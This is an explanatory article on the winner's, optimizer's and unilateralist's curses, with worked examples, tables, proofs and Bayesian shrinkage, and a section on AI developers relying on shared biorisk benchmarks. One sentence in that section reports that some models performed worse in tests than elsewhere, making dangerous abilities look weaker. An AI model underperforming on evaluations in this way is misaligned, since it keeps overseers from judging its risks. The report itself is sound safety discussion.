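# The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse as the mathematics of the unilateralist's curse

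## What are the winner's curse, the optimizer's curse and the unilateralist's curse?

The winner's curse, the optimizer's curse and the unilateralist's curse are three ways in which honest estimates lead to disappointing or harmful decisions. The winner's curse occurs in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the object's value, and so tends to overpay. The optimizer's curse occurs in decision analysis, when someone estimates the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate. On average, that option is worth less than its estimate. The unilateralist's curse concerns actions that any one of several well-meaning people, firms or governments can take alone. Such actions happen more often than is best for everyone, because it takes only one actor who overestimates their value.

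All three curses have the same statistical cause. People act on high estimates, which are more likely than other estimates to be too high. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises only because of which estimates people act on.

### Five estimates of one action

Suppose five landowners live around a lake, and any of them could stock it with a new species of fish. The fish would attract anglers but eat the native fish. On balance, the district would lose $1 million, whoever released them. None of the owners knows this. Each cares only about the district, independently estimates what the fish would be worth to it, and will release them if the estimate is above zero. The five estimates, in millions of dollars, are −2.1, −1.4, −0.9, −0.8 and +0.2. Four owners hold back, but the fifth releases the fish, and the district loses $1 million.

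The estimation error is the estimate minus the true value. Here the errors are −1.1, −0.4, +0.1, +0.2 and +1.2. They add up to zero, so the average of the five estimates is exactly right. Five errors rarely cancel exactly, but the errors of an unbiased estimate average zero over many repetitions. The owner who released the fish may well be unbiased in this sense, and over a hundred lakes would guess too low about as often as too high. On this lake the owner happened to guess too high, and released the fish on the basis of that guess.

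The standard deviation measures the typical size of an error. Suppose it is $1 million for each owner, and the errors follow the normal curve, a symmetrical bell shape in which small errors are common and large ones rare. About 68% of errors then fall within one standard deviation of zero, so about 16% are more than one standard deviation too high. An error that large makes a loss of $1 million look like a gain. A lake with a single owner would therefore get the fish about one time in six. With five equally careful owners, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is about 58%.

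The story assumes that the fish have a common value, meaning a value that is the same for every actor but known to none of them. The owners therefore disagree about a fact, and not because some like fishing more than others. The story also assumes that their errors are independent. If all five had relied on one biologist's report, they would have shared one error, and five owners would have been no more dangerous than one.

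### A bidder among bidders

The winner's curse, the oldest of the three ideas, came out of auctions for oil leases. In the early 1960s the Atlantic Refining Company bid for drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico and won virtually every one it bid on, which left it short of money for a couple of years. Management asked the research department for a better method. Ed Capen, a geophysicist there, later told the story to the petroleum geologists' magazine AAPG Explorer. His colleague Bill Campbell started from an academic theory of bidding and cut the company's bids by about 30%. Others had seen the problem too, so the geologists lowered their estimates of success and the geophysicists reduced the size of the targets. Together, these cuts made the bids so low that the company bought nothing at the next sale.

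Knowing to bid less was apparently of little use without knowing how much less. Campbell and Bob Clapp, who had joined the work, corrected an error in the theory and simulated bidding on a computer with 20,000 random trials. By 1967 the company, which had become Atlantic Richfield after a merger, was using the results to set its bids. Capen, Clapp and Campbell published the reasoning in a 1971 article in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology*, which introduced the term "winner's curse".

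Suppose a tract of seabed would be worth $10 million to any company that drilled it. Five companies estimate its value with the same five errors as the landowners, arriving at $8.9, $9.6, $10.1, $10.2 and $11.2 million. To leave a margin for profit, each bids 5% below its estimate. The company with the highest estimate wins, pays $10.64 million, and loses $640,000. Had all five left a margin of 20%, the same company would have won at $8.96 million and made a profit of $1.04 million, less than half of the $2.24 million it expected. The economist Richard Thaler, whose survey *The Winner's Curse* (1988) made the idea widely known, counted both outcomes as the curse. The winner either loses money or, in a milder version, finds that the object is worth less than the estimate and is merely disappointed.

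An auction thus tends to select the bidder with the largest upward error. A company's estimates can be right on average across all the tracts it bids on and still be too optimistic about the tracts it wins, since it tends to lose the ones it undervalued. Capen, Clapp and Campbell put this forward as a hypothesis about oil and gas leases, and *On Competitive Bidding*, published in 1975, developed a formal model that supported it and showed that it holds much more generally. The problem gets worse as the number of rivals grows. The three engineers wrote that a company may feel fine after beating two or three rivals but should feel "ill" after beating 50.

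Lease records are needed to show whether real companies overpaid, because a bidder who understands the problem can bid low enough to allow for it. Atlantic Richfield had a reason to want its rivals to understand it too, because the whole industry would pay less if every company lowered its bids. The company's head of research called publication "legalized collusion".

### An option among options

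The same overestimate can occur without rivals. Suppose a single manager has five projects to choose from, each actually worth $10 million, and the analysts' estimates contain the same five errors as before. The manager picks the project with an estimate of $11.2 million and gets $10 million. The choice was as good as any other available, but the forecast was $1.2 million too high for the one project the manager will now watch closely.

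In *The Optimizer's Curse*, the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler (2006) showed that a decision maker who takes the value estimates for several options at face value and picks the option with the highest one should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. They called this the "optimizer's curse". It resembles Thaler's milder version of the winner's curse. As a remedy, Smith and Winkler proposed using Bayesian statistics to combine each estimate with what the decision maker expected beforehand, and they described the result as "disciplined skepticism".

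Others had noticed the effect earlier. Keith Brown pointed out in 1974 that a firm which considers many investment projects and adopts a few will tend to earn less from them than it projected, even if the projections are unbiased for the full set. In 1984 J. R. Harrison and James March gave the name "postdecision surprise" to outcomes that are systematically worse than the decision maker expected, and tied it to decisions with great uncertainty or many alternatives. Thaler applied their point to a university department hiring an assistant professor. Interviewing more candidates makes the person hired more likely to fall short of the department's expectations, but it also gets the department a better hire, so the curse is not a reason to interview fewer people.

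People keep rediscovering the idea, in part because few read the papers. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, credits the term to Smith and Winkler and mentions the blogger's own overlapping analysis, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", which appeared a year after theirs and collected three citations in about 20 years.

People who do not know about the selection effect tend to blame the forecasters. *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition* (Rasmusen, 1992) cites a survey of financial officers at large American companies in which 80% thought the revenue forecasts in investment proposals were too high. Of the officers surveyed, 37% attributed this to intent and 36% to inexperience. They may have been right about some of their colleagues, but they would have formed much the same impression of honest and competent forecasters, because firms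 drop the projects with low estimates and see results only for the ones they adopt.

### An actor among actors

The lake is an example of the unilateralist's curse, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Thomas Douglas and the researcher Anders Sandberg worked out at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. A draft existed by 2012, when Armstrong (2012) wrote an addendum to it, *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) presented the argument in a working paper, *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, and a journal article followed in 2016. They consider a group of agents, any of whom can undertake an initiative whatever the others think. The initiative's value is its contribution to the common good, which is the same whoever undertakes it. Each agent judges that value independently and with some error. If the true value is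 negative, the chance that at least one agent will think it positive and go ahead increases with the number of agents.

A naive actor is an agent who acts whenever their own estimate is above zero, as all five landowners did. The landowners were not selfish, and Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, stressed that their model assumes neither self-interest nor any lean towards optimism in the individual estimates. The bias appears only at the level of the group. They contrasted it with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result on the reliability of large groups, which they read as a claim that the average estimate tends to move closer to the truth as a group of reasonably good judges grows. When anyone can act alone, however, the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts, and it moves further above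 the truth as the group grows.

The unilateralist's curse has the same basic structure as the winner's curse, as Bostrom and colleagues noted. However, a bidder wants to profit and bears the loss personally, whereas a unilateralist wants to do good and the loss falls on everyone, including the people who judged correctly and held back. An auction always has a highest bid, and the damage depends on how much the winner pays. In the unilateralist's curse there is no price, and the highest estimate does harm only if it is above zero while the true value is below zero. When the action is beneficial, having many people able to take it helps, since one or two overly cautious people cannot prevent it.

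One of Bostrom and colleagues' examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people there could have introduced them in the middle of the nineteenth century. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, had a dozen or two sent from England, reportedly remarking that a few rabbits "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The impact of integrating rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus (K5) release* reports that rabbits still affect 322 of Australia's listed threatened species and cost its farms more than 200 million Australian dollars a year.

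Austin's estimate was badly wrong but perhaps not foolish, because seventy years of fairly harmless rabbits would have made the danger look small. Settlers had kept domestic rabbits since 1788, and according to *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*, a review of the virus that Australia later used against rabbits, these had spread only locally. Austin's motive fits the model less well, because he also wanted something to hunt, and the model assumes that nobody acts for private benefit.

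Their other main example is the publication of how a hydrogen bomb works. Until the late 1970s probably only a handful of governments knew this, and each had decided to keep it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it in 1979. They believed that secrecy fuelled the Cold War by leaving nuclear policy to a security elite, and they judged that ending the secrecy was worth the risk of helping countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to build the weapon. Once the magazine published, the governments' silence could no longer keep the mechanism secret. Bostrom and colleagues thought it was perhaps too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong, and the governments surely had national as well as altruistic reasons for silence. The case shows that one actor can easily override everyone else's judgement, whether or not that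 actor is right.

Developers of artificial intelligence are a current example, because several of them can each build or release a system whose dangers nobody can yet measure well. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe, and that the least cautious may then determine the outcome. Informed opinion does vary widely. Rendall and colleagues consider human extinction a real possibility, while according to *Why They Disagree* (2025), the AI researcher Yann LeCun holds that the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable through gradual development. Developers also have commercial motives and fear being overtaken, and either could make them reckless, but the unilateralist's curse would remain even without those pressures. Its strength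 depends partly on how many actors could build a dangerous system. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks, but probably far fewer could build a dangerous system.

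## How does the largest error grow with the number of actors?

The risk at the lake is 16% with one owner and 58% with five. Both figures come from a short calculation about the largest estimation error, and the same calculation works for any number of actors and any size of error.

### From one actor's risk to the group's

Let V be the true value of the action, which is −$1 million in the lake case. Each actor's estimate is V plus an error. Let F(x) be the probability that a single error is x million dollars or less. For normal errors with a standard deviation of $1 million, F(1) is 0.841, so 84.1% of estimates are no more than $1 million too high.

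The largest of several errors is x or less only if every one of them is x or less. When the errors are independent, the probabilities multiply, so for N actors:

P(largest error ≤ x) = F(x)^N

The largest error is an order statistic, the value at a given rank in a sorted list of random values.

An actor's estimate is above zero when their error is larger than −V. If all the actors are naive, "someone acts" and "the largest estimate is positive" are therefore the same event. The model that Bostrom and colleagues set out follows directly. The probability that a given actor mistakes a harmful action for a good one is

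p = 1 − F(−V)

and the probability that at least one of N actors does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V)^N

At the lake, p is 15.9%, so each owner has an 84.1% chance of holding back. The chance that all five hold back is 0.841^5, or 42.2%, which leaves a 57.8% chance that at least one owner releases the fish.

The table below gives the chance that someone acts when the errors are normal and the true value is one, two or three standard deviations below zero.

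| Number of actors | True value one standard deviation below zero | Two below | Three below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 4.5% | 0.27% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 8.8% | 0.54% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 10.9% | 0.67% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 20.6% | 1.3% |
| 30 | 99.4% | 49.9% | 4.0% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 90.0% | 12.6% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 49.1% |

Bostrom and colleagues write that the probability in the first of these cases passes 50% with four agents. It is actually slightly below 50% with four and passes it with five, but their argument doesn't depend on the difference.

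The risk rises steeply as the true value approaches zero from below. The chance that at least one of five actors takes the action is 11% if its value is two standard deviations below zero, and 84% if it is half a standard deviation below. If the action is barely harmful, almost any overestimate will lead an actor to take it, so each actor has nearly a one-in-two chance of getting it wrong, and all five get it right only about one time in 32.

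For a given number of actors, the risk depends only on the ratio of the harm to the typical error, so the same table shows how the accuracy of the estimates affects it. If the lake owners halved their typical error to $500,000, a loss of $1 million would be two standard deviations below zero, and the five owners' combined risk would fall from 58% to 11%. That is lower than the 16% risk from a single owner with the original error. If their typical error doubled to $2 million, the combined risk would rise to 84%. Careful investigation can therefore reduce the risk more than preventing four of the five owners from acting, provided that it halves the errors.

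### How far the highest estimate overshoots

The same distribution gives the average size of the largest error. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, explains that this average is above zero, even though the individual errors average zero, because taking the maximum moves the whole distribution upwards. An error of size x is N × F(x)^(N−1) times as common among largest errors as among single errors. With five actors, this ratio is close to five for very large overestimates. It falls to one for an overestimate of 0.44 standard deviations and to less than a third for an error of zero. A large underestimate is almost never the largest of five errors.

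For two actors, the average largest error can be worked out by hand. The larger of two errors is their midpoint plus half the gap between them. The midpoint of two unbiased errors averages zero, so the average largest error is half the average gap. For independent normal errors, that is 1/√π, or 0.56 standard deviations. Larger groups need numerical integration. Smith and Winkler calculated the averages for up to ten options in their work on the optimizer's curse, and their figures also apply to actors because both cases involve the largest of N normal errors. The average is 0.85 standard deviations for three actors, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. The lake owner who overestimated by $1.2 million was therefore about as wrong as the most optimistic of five owners is on average.

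Each additional actor raises the average largest error by less than the one before. The second raises it by 0.56 standard deviations, the third by 0.28 and the tenth by about 0.05. The increases shrink because large errors quickly become rare under the normal curve. The chance of an error beyond x standard deviations falls roughly in proportion to e^(−x²/2), where e is about 2.718. The largest of N errors tends to lie near the point that about one error in N exceeds. Setting N × e^(−x²/2) equal to one gives x = √(2 ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm, so doubling x requires raising N to the fourth power.

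Textbooks often use √(2 ln N) to estimate the average largest error, but it is too high for realistic numbers of actors. In *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014) urge statisticians to stop using it unless N is "fantastically large". They suggest using the value that a single error has a probability of about 0.56/N of exceeding. For 50 actors, this gives 2.28 standard deviations, while the true average is 2.25. The next table compares the average with √(2 ln N), both in standard deviations.

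| Number of actors | Average largest error | √(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.80 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 3.53 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 |
| 1 million | 4.86 | 5.26 |
| 1 billion | 6.09 | 6.44 |

If the errors follow a normal curve, the largest error among a billion independent actors would be only about four times as big as the largest among ten. The largest error can grow much faster if the errors have a heavy tail.

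### Why the risk climbs while the overestimate crawls

The average amount by which the highest estimate exceeds the truth grows little after the first few actors, but the chance of a harmful action keeps climbing towards certainty. That chance depends on whether the highest estimate exceeds a fixed threshold. Once the typical largest error is near the threshold, a small further rise carries it over most of the time. The largest error also becomes more predictable as the group grows, with its standard deviation falling from 1 for a single actor to 0.67 for five and 0.59 for ten.

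The chance that nobody acts shrinks by the same factor with every additional actor. At the lake that factor is 0.841, so the chance is about a half with four owners and about a tenth with 13. For a more harmful action the factor is closer to one, and the decline starts slowly. While the chance that someone acts is still small, it is close to N × p, so doubling the number of actors roughly doubles it. In the table of risks, for an action three standard deviations below zero, ten actors run about ten times the risk of one.

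The number of actors needed for even odds is about 0.69/p. This is about 30 for an action two standard deviations below zero, just over 500 at three, about 22,000 at four, and 2.4 million at five. The largest likely error therefore grows slowly with the size of the group, as the average overestimate does, because each additional standard deviation requires a much larger group. For a small group with normal errors, the main danger is an action that is moderately harmful compared with the uncertainty about it, since almost nobody would mistake an action five standard deviations below zero for a good one.

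Larger groups are exposed to worse mistakes. The average loss from a harmful action is the size of the harm multiplied by the chance that someone takes it. With five actors, an action one standard deviation below zero causes an average loss of 0.58 standard deviations. An action three below causes an average loss of only 0.02, because each actor will almost certainly see that it is harmful. With 500 actors, these losses rise to 1.0 and about 1.5, so leaving the more harmful action open to everyone now causes the larger average loss.

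In a note to their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong action rises towards 100% as the number of actors grows, unless errors have a limit and the harm is greater than that limit. In that case, no actor will ever mistake the action for a good one. A lake owner who could never be wrong by more than $900,000 would not release fish that do $1 million of harm, and neither would a thousand such owners. Normally distributed errors have no such limit. Errors in practice may have one, for instance when an action destroys something of known value and its possible benefits are plainly small, but it is hard to be sure of a limit when the risk is new.

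The theorem holds even if the errors do not average zero. Suppose every lake owner cautiously guessed $1 million too low on average, with the same random error as before. A typical owner would then estimate the value of the fish at two standard deviations below zero, and the risk with five owners would fall from 58% to 11%. With 30 owners, it would rise back to about 50%. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a bias towards optimism would also make a single actor dangerous, so they treat it as a separate problem from the curse.

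### When actors make the same mistake

So far the errors have been independent, but real errors seldom are, because scientists read the same papers and governments buy the same satellite images. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that real agents probably do not have independent information, and that allowing for this would make the model far more complex.

Smith and Winkler gave a simple illustration for two options that also applies to two actors. Suppose each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and on average the higher estimate overshoots by half the fixed amount. If the two errors are always identical, the chance is 50% and the average overshoot is zero, the same as with one actor.

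Most real cases lie between these extremes. One can describe them by splitting each actor's error into two parts:

error = shared part + private part

The shared part of the error is the same for every actor and comes from common data, methods or assumptions. The private part is independent for each actor and comes from their own investigations and judgement. If the two parts are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up to the variance of the whole error. The correlation between any two actors' errors is then the shared part's variance divided by the total variance.

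Adding the same number to every estimate does not change their order. The most optimistic actor is therefore the one with the largest private part, and

largest error = shared part + largest private part

The shared part of the error averages zero over many decisions, however many actors there are, so only the private part contributes to the selection effect. For normal errors, the average overestimate is the figure for independent actors multiplied by the square root of the private share of the variance. If half of the variance is shared, the average for five actors falls from 1.16 standard deviations to 0.82. If 90% is shared, it falls to 0.37. *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Owen and Steck, 1962) shows how to obtain the averages for equally correlated normal errors from those for independent ones. The method also covers negative correlations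 and ranks other than the largest.

A negative correlation between actors' errors makes the largest error bigger. If two actors' errors were always exactly opposite, one of them would always be too high, and the average overestimate would be 0.80 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 for independent errors. This could happen if two analysts started from opposite assumptions about the same unknown. Large groups can hardly have this pattern, because two actors whose errors are both opposite to a third's must have the same error as each other.

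Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, states that the average largest normal error cannot exceed √(2 ln N) standard deviations, even when the errors are dependent. If errors are measured in standard deviations and t is any positive number, then e^(t × largest error) is one of the N terms e^(t × error), so it cannot exceed their sum. Each term averages e^(t²/2), so the sum averages N × e^(t²/2), whether or not the errors are independent. Since the exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials, t × (average largest error) is at most ln N + t²/2. Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2 ln N) gives the limit. So although √(2 ln N) overstates the average for independent actors, it is still useful as an upper limit when nobody knows how their errors are related.

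A shared error still affects whether anyone acts. If it is large and positive, it raises every estimate at once, and several actors may go ahead together. If it is negative, everyone becomes more cautious. Correlation doesn't change each actor's chance p of a mistake, so the average number of mistaken actors remains N × p. But shared errors concentrate the mistakes on fewer occasions, when many actors are wrong together, whereas independent errors often leave just one actor wrong.

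### Twelve developers and the same safety tests

AI developers share some of their evidence about danger. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks by November 2025 describing how they plan to test and control their most capable models before release. Many of the tests come from outside the companies. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio builds benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) to measure whether a model could help someone misuse biology. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *2025 in Review* that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in their documents on models or risk, and that several leading developers license them.

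Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined what eight developers had disclosed about their tests for biological risk. Benchmarks made up about 40% of these tests at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind, and the same three public benchmarks were the most common. One was SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can solve practical problems in virology labs. Ho and Berg thought that benchmarks almost always miss some real-world complexity, and that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk but a high score is hard to interpret.

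If a benchmark misses something important, every developer who relies on it may make the same mistake. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a wider gap between models' performance in pre-release tests and their behavior in use, and notes that such tests cannot anticipate every way a model might fail. In experiments, some models have also performed worse in tests than in other settings, which would make a dangerous ability look weaker than it is.

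Developers also have private sources of error. Ho and Berg found that companies disclosed little about most of their other tests, some of which they had designed themselves. Four of the eight developers had apparently published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk. Two companies with identical test results could still disagree about how much good a model would do.

Suppose that 12 developers could each release a model with the same new ability in biology, and that its release would do $2 billion more harm than good, whoever released it. Each developer's estimate of the net benefit has an error with a standard deviation of $1 billion. Shared tests contribute an error with a standard deviation of $800 million, and private judgement contributes one of $600 million. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, 64% of the variance is shared. These numbers are illustrative, and the true split could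 be very different.

The next table compares this case with the two extremes. In all three rows, each developer has a 2.3% chance of wrongly favouring release.

| Source of the errors | Chance that at least one developer favours release | Average number who favour it when anyone does |
|---|---|---|
| All private | 24.1% | 1.1 |
| 64% shared, 36% private | 12.0% | 2.3 |
| All shared | 2.3% | 12 |

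In this example, relying on the same tests halves the chance of a harmful release compared with 12 fully independent assessments. For this action, the 12 developers pose about as much risk as five or six independent ones. Adding developers also adds less risk. Doubling their number to 24 would raise the risk from 24% to 42% with private errors, but only from 12% to 17% with the mixture of shared and private errors.

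The benefit depends on a second release doing no further harm. If every release did another $2 billion of damage, the average loss would be about $550 million in all three rows, because the average number of mistaken developers is the same. Shared tests would make harm less frequent but greater when it occurred.

In the mixed case, most of the danger comes from occasions when the tests are badly wrong. If the tests are exactly right, private errors alone lead to a release only about 0.5% of the time. If the tests make the model look $800 million better than it is, the chance of release is 24%. With an error of $1.6 billion, the chance is 97%, and on average three of the 12 developers favour release. With an error of $2.4 billion, a typical developer sees a net benefit of $400 million and about nine of the 12 favour release, so even a majority vote would usually approve the model. Agreement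 among developers is weak evidence of safety when they all rely on the same test results.

Better tests and better private judgement would both reduce the risk. Perfect tests would leave only the private errors and a 0.5% chance of a release, while perfect private judgement would leave only the tests' error and a 0.6% chance. If a release happened despite perfect tests, there would usually be 11 developers who could see the mistake, whereas none could if it happened despite perfect private judgement.

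## What does the optimizer's curse prove, and how far does it carry over?

When several options are equally good, the average disappointment from picking the one with the highest estimate equals the average largest error. Smith and Winkler proved that the optimizer's curse also holds when options differ in value and analysts estimate some more accurately than others, as they usually do. If the estimates are unbiased, the option with the highest estimate is on average worth no more than that estimate, and it is worth less unless the best option is certain to get the highest estimate. They defined an option's true value as what an analysis with unlimited time and money would find. A company might spend $50,000 on a study when finding the true value would cost millions.

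### A proof in two comparisons

Ben-Haim gives a short version of the proof. Call the option with the highest estimate the chosen option, and the one with the highest true value the best option. They may or may not be the same. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, or the manager would not have chosen it. Its true value is at most as high as the best option's. Therefore:

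chosen estimate − chosen true value ≥ best estimate − best true value

The left side is the manager's disappointment. The right side is the estimation error for the best option, which averages zero because the true values alone determine which option is best. The disappointment therefore averages zero or more.

Suppose project A is worth $10 million and project B $9 million, and the estimates are $9.5 million for A and $10.4 million for B. The manager picks B and is disappointed by $1.4 million, while A's estimate was $0.5 million too low. The two errors differ by $1.9 million, of which $0.9 million is because B's estimate was higher than A's and $1 million is because B's true value was lower. Neither part can be negative, because the manager picks the project with the highest estimate and A is the project with the highest true value.

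The proof works for errors with any distribution, whether or not they are independent or equally large. It needs an unbiased estimate only for the option that is actually best.

### How quickly the disappointment fades

Disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good, since even perfect estimates of them would be equal. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with equally spaced true values and normal errors. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants pointed out that their original figures for the average disappointment were wrong, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them. The table gives some of the results, with the disappointment and the gaps between true values in standard deviations of the error.

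| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average disappointment, corrected | As printed in 2006 | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 73% |
| 1.6 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 87% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 98% |

Disappointment still falls as the gaps between the options' values widen, but much more slowly than the paper suggested. Ben-Haim's 2019 lecture notes reproduce the uncorrected figures, twelve years after the correction.

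Smith and Winkler blamed an error in their simulation model. The old figures are within about 0.01 of a different quantity, the average gap between the highest estimate and the true value of the *best* option. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) calls this gap the global winner's curse, and the gap between the highest estimate and the chosen option's own value the selective winner's curse. The selective curse equals the global curse plus regret, the value lost by not choosing the best option. For projects A and B, the $1.4 million of disappointment is a global curse of $0.4 million plus $1 million of regret. In the simulation with a gap of one standard deviation, the disappointment of 0.54 is a global curse of 0.22 plus regret of 0.32, so most of it comes from picking the wrong option.

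### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is shrinkage. The decision maker starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values before any analysis, and uses each estimate to update it. If the true values and the errors are both normal and independent, the updated expectation, or posterior mean, is a weighted average:

posterior mean = a × estimate + (1 − a) × prior mean

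a = (spread of true values)² ÷ [(spread of true values)² + (spread of errors)²]

Both spreads are standard deviations. The factor a is close to one for precise estimates and close to zero for very noisy ones.

In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal applied the formula to 30 imaginary charities. The number of lives each saves per million dollars has a prior mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 50. The shrinkage factor is therefore 100² ÷ (100² + 50²), or 0.8, so an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200. In 10,000 simulations, the top-ranked charity typically saved about 50 fewer lives than its estimate. After shrinkage, overestimates and underestimates were equally common. Calculating from the normal distribution gives a similar result. The highest of the 30 estimates averages 228 lives, and the charity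 behind it saves 183 on average, or 0.8 times as many.

Shrinkage works because the posterior mean already accounts for every estimate the manager has seen. Those estimates also determine which option the manager picks, so the choice gives the manager no new information about that option's value. For any set of estimates, the chosen option's value equals its posterior mean on average, so the expected disappointment is zero. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post on Smith and Winkler's paper, adds a proof that choosing by posterior mean yields at least as much value on average as choosing by the raw estimates.

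The gain in value comes when some estimates are noisier than others. In a second simulation, titotal made half of the charities speculative, with the same spread of true effects but an error spread of 200. Their shrinkage factor is 0.2, so a speculative charity needs an estimate four times as high as a well-tested one to rank equally. Ranking by raw estimates put a speculative charity first 93% of the time, and about 70% of the choices between the top speculative and the top well-tested charity were wrong. With shrinkage, a well-tested charity came first 90% of the time, and 75% of the choices were right.

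### Where does the prior come from?

Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, called the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward". Christian Smith, who had worked as an analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, disagreed in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), a post on the site Coverage Critic. A wrong-way reduction, a term from the writer David Chapman, replaces a hard problem with a simple method that requires something people usually lack. Christian Smith thought shrinkage might be excellent for an organisation with many past forecasts and precise measurements of the results. Most charitable programmes have neither, and being ignorant about a programme's effects does not give you a probability distribution for them.

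His example was GiveWell's case for treating children for parasitic worms, which relied on follow-ups to a single study. The children in that study had far heavier infections than are typical today, and their later gains in income were large and hard to explain by better health. It is hard to say what spread of effects anyone should have expected beforehand.

A correction based on the wrong prior can be too small or too large. If titotal's evaluators thought the charities' true effects had a spread of 200 instead of 100, they would expect 215 lives from the top charity and remove less than a third of the overestimate. If they thought the spread was 50, they would expect 114 lives, which is 69 too low and a larger error than the one they set out to correct. They would also overcorrect if several charities shared errors, as titotal notes, or if earlier scrutiny had already removed some of the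 luck.

In a discussion of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum (2019), one critic replied that anyone can specify a prior, and that a particular prior is as hard to attack as it is to defend. The critic added that other ways of choosing have their own curses. Christian Smith favoured charities that look promising under several models, but the charity that passes the most models will tend to be one that was lucky in its models. Smith answered that the whole worry was whether the priors were reliable.

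The objection is a good argument against any precise correction, but it does not justify taking estimates at face value. Doing so means using a shrinkage factor of one, which is right only if the true values vary enormously more than the errors. GiveWell makes no explicit adjustment for the optimizer's curse and relies on close scrutiny of each programme. According to titotal, however, it multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming by 0.13 because the result might not replicate, which is severe shrinkage for one programme.

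Sometimes a prior can be estimated from the options themselves. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post imagined ten boxes of gold coins, each with a label that is off by the difference between two dice rolls. One box has a reliable label of 50. The other nine have labels of 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, with errors from twenty-sided dice. These nine labels average 48.6 and vary only slightly more than they would from the dice alone, so nearly all of their spread is noise. Shrinking the 60 towards the average gives about 49, so the reliable box is the better choice. The other nine boxes in fact held 45 coins each.

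Past studies can serve the same purpose. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (van Zwet and Gelman, 2020) recommends using a collection of similar studies to estimate how large effects usually are relative to their noise. Technology companies run enough experiments to do this routinely. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) reports that a new form of shrinkage reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and in real experiments at Meta, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong. For a one-off decision about a new technology, there is no such collection of similar studies.

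### When correction helps

A manager with no prior can use one set of data to choose an option and another to forecast its value. If the two sets have independent errors, the second estimate is unbiased, because its errors had no influence on the choice. But the manager then has less data for making the choice.

Berman and colleagues compared this approach with several others in simulated experiments on two treatments. When the two treatments were equally good, cross-fitting gave the least biased forecasts. Cross-fitting splits the data in two, chooses a treatment using each half, forecasts its result using the other half, and averages the two forecasts. When the treatments differed by 0.8 standard deviations of the outcome, the uncorrected average did best, because the winner was usually the better treatment and correction mostly added noise. In simulations that mimicked the commercial testing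 platform Optimizely, cross-fitting again gave the least biased forecasts, and shrinkage gave the smallest squared errors.

The uncorrected averages from the full data were consistently the best basis for picking the treatment. If 100 people take part and the treatments differ by 0.2 standard deviations, Berman and colleagues' formula implies a 16% chance of choosing the worse treatment with all the data and a 24% chance with half. A company that wants the best treatment should therefore choose using all its data and correct the forecast afterwards.

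All of these methods can fail if the estimates are biased to begin with. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined studies that fit a statistical model to data, use it to choose the best decision, and report how much that decision would improve results. They found 55 such studies in *Management Science* over ten years. Of these, 53 used a model's predictions to judge the benefit, and 35 of those 53 used the same model that had chosen the decision.

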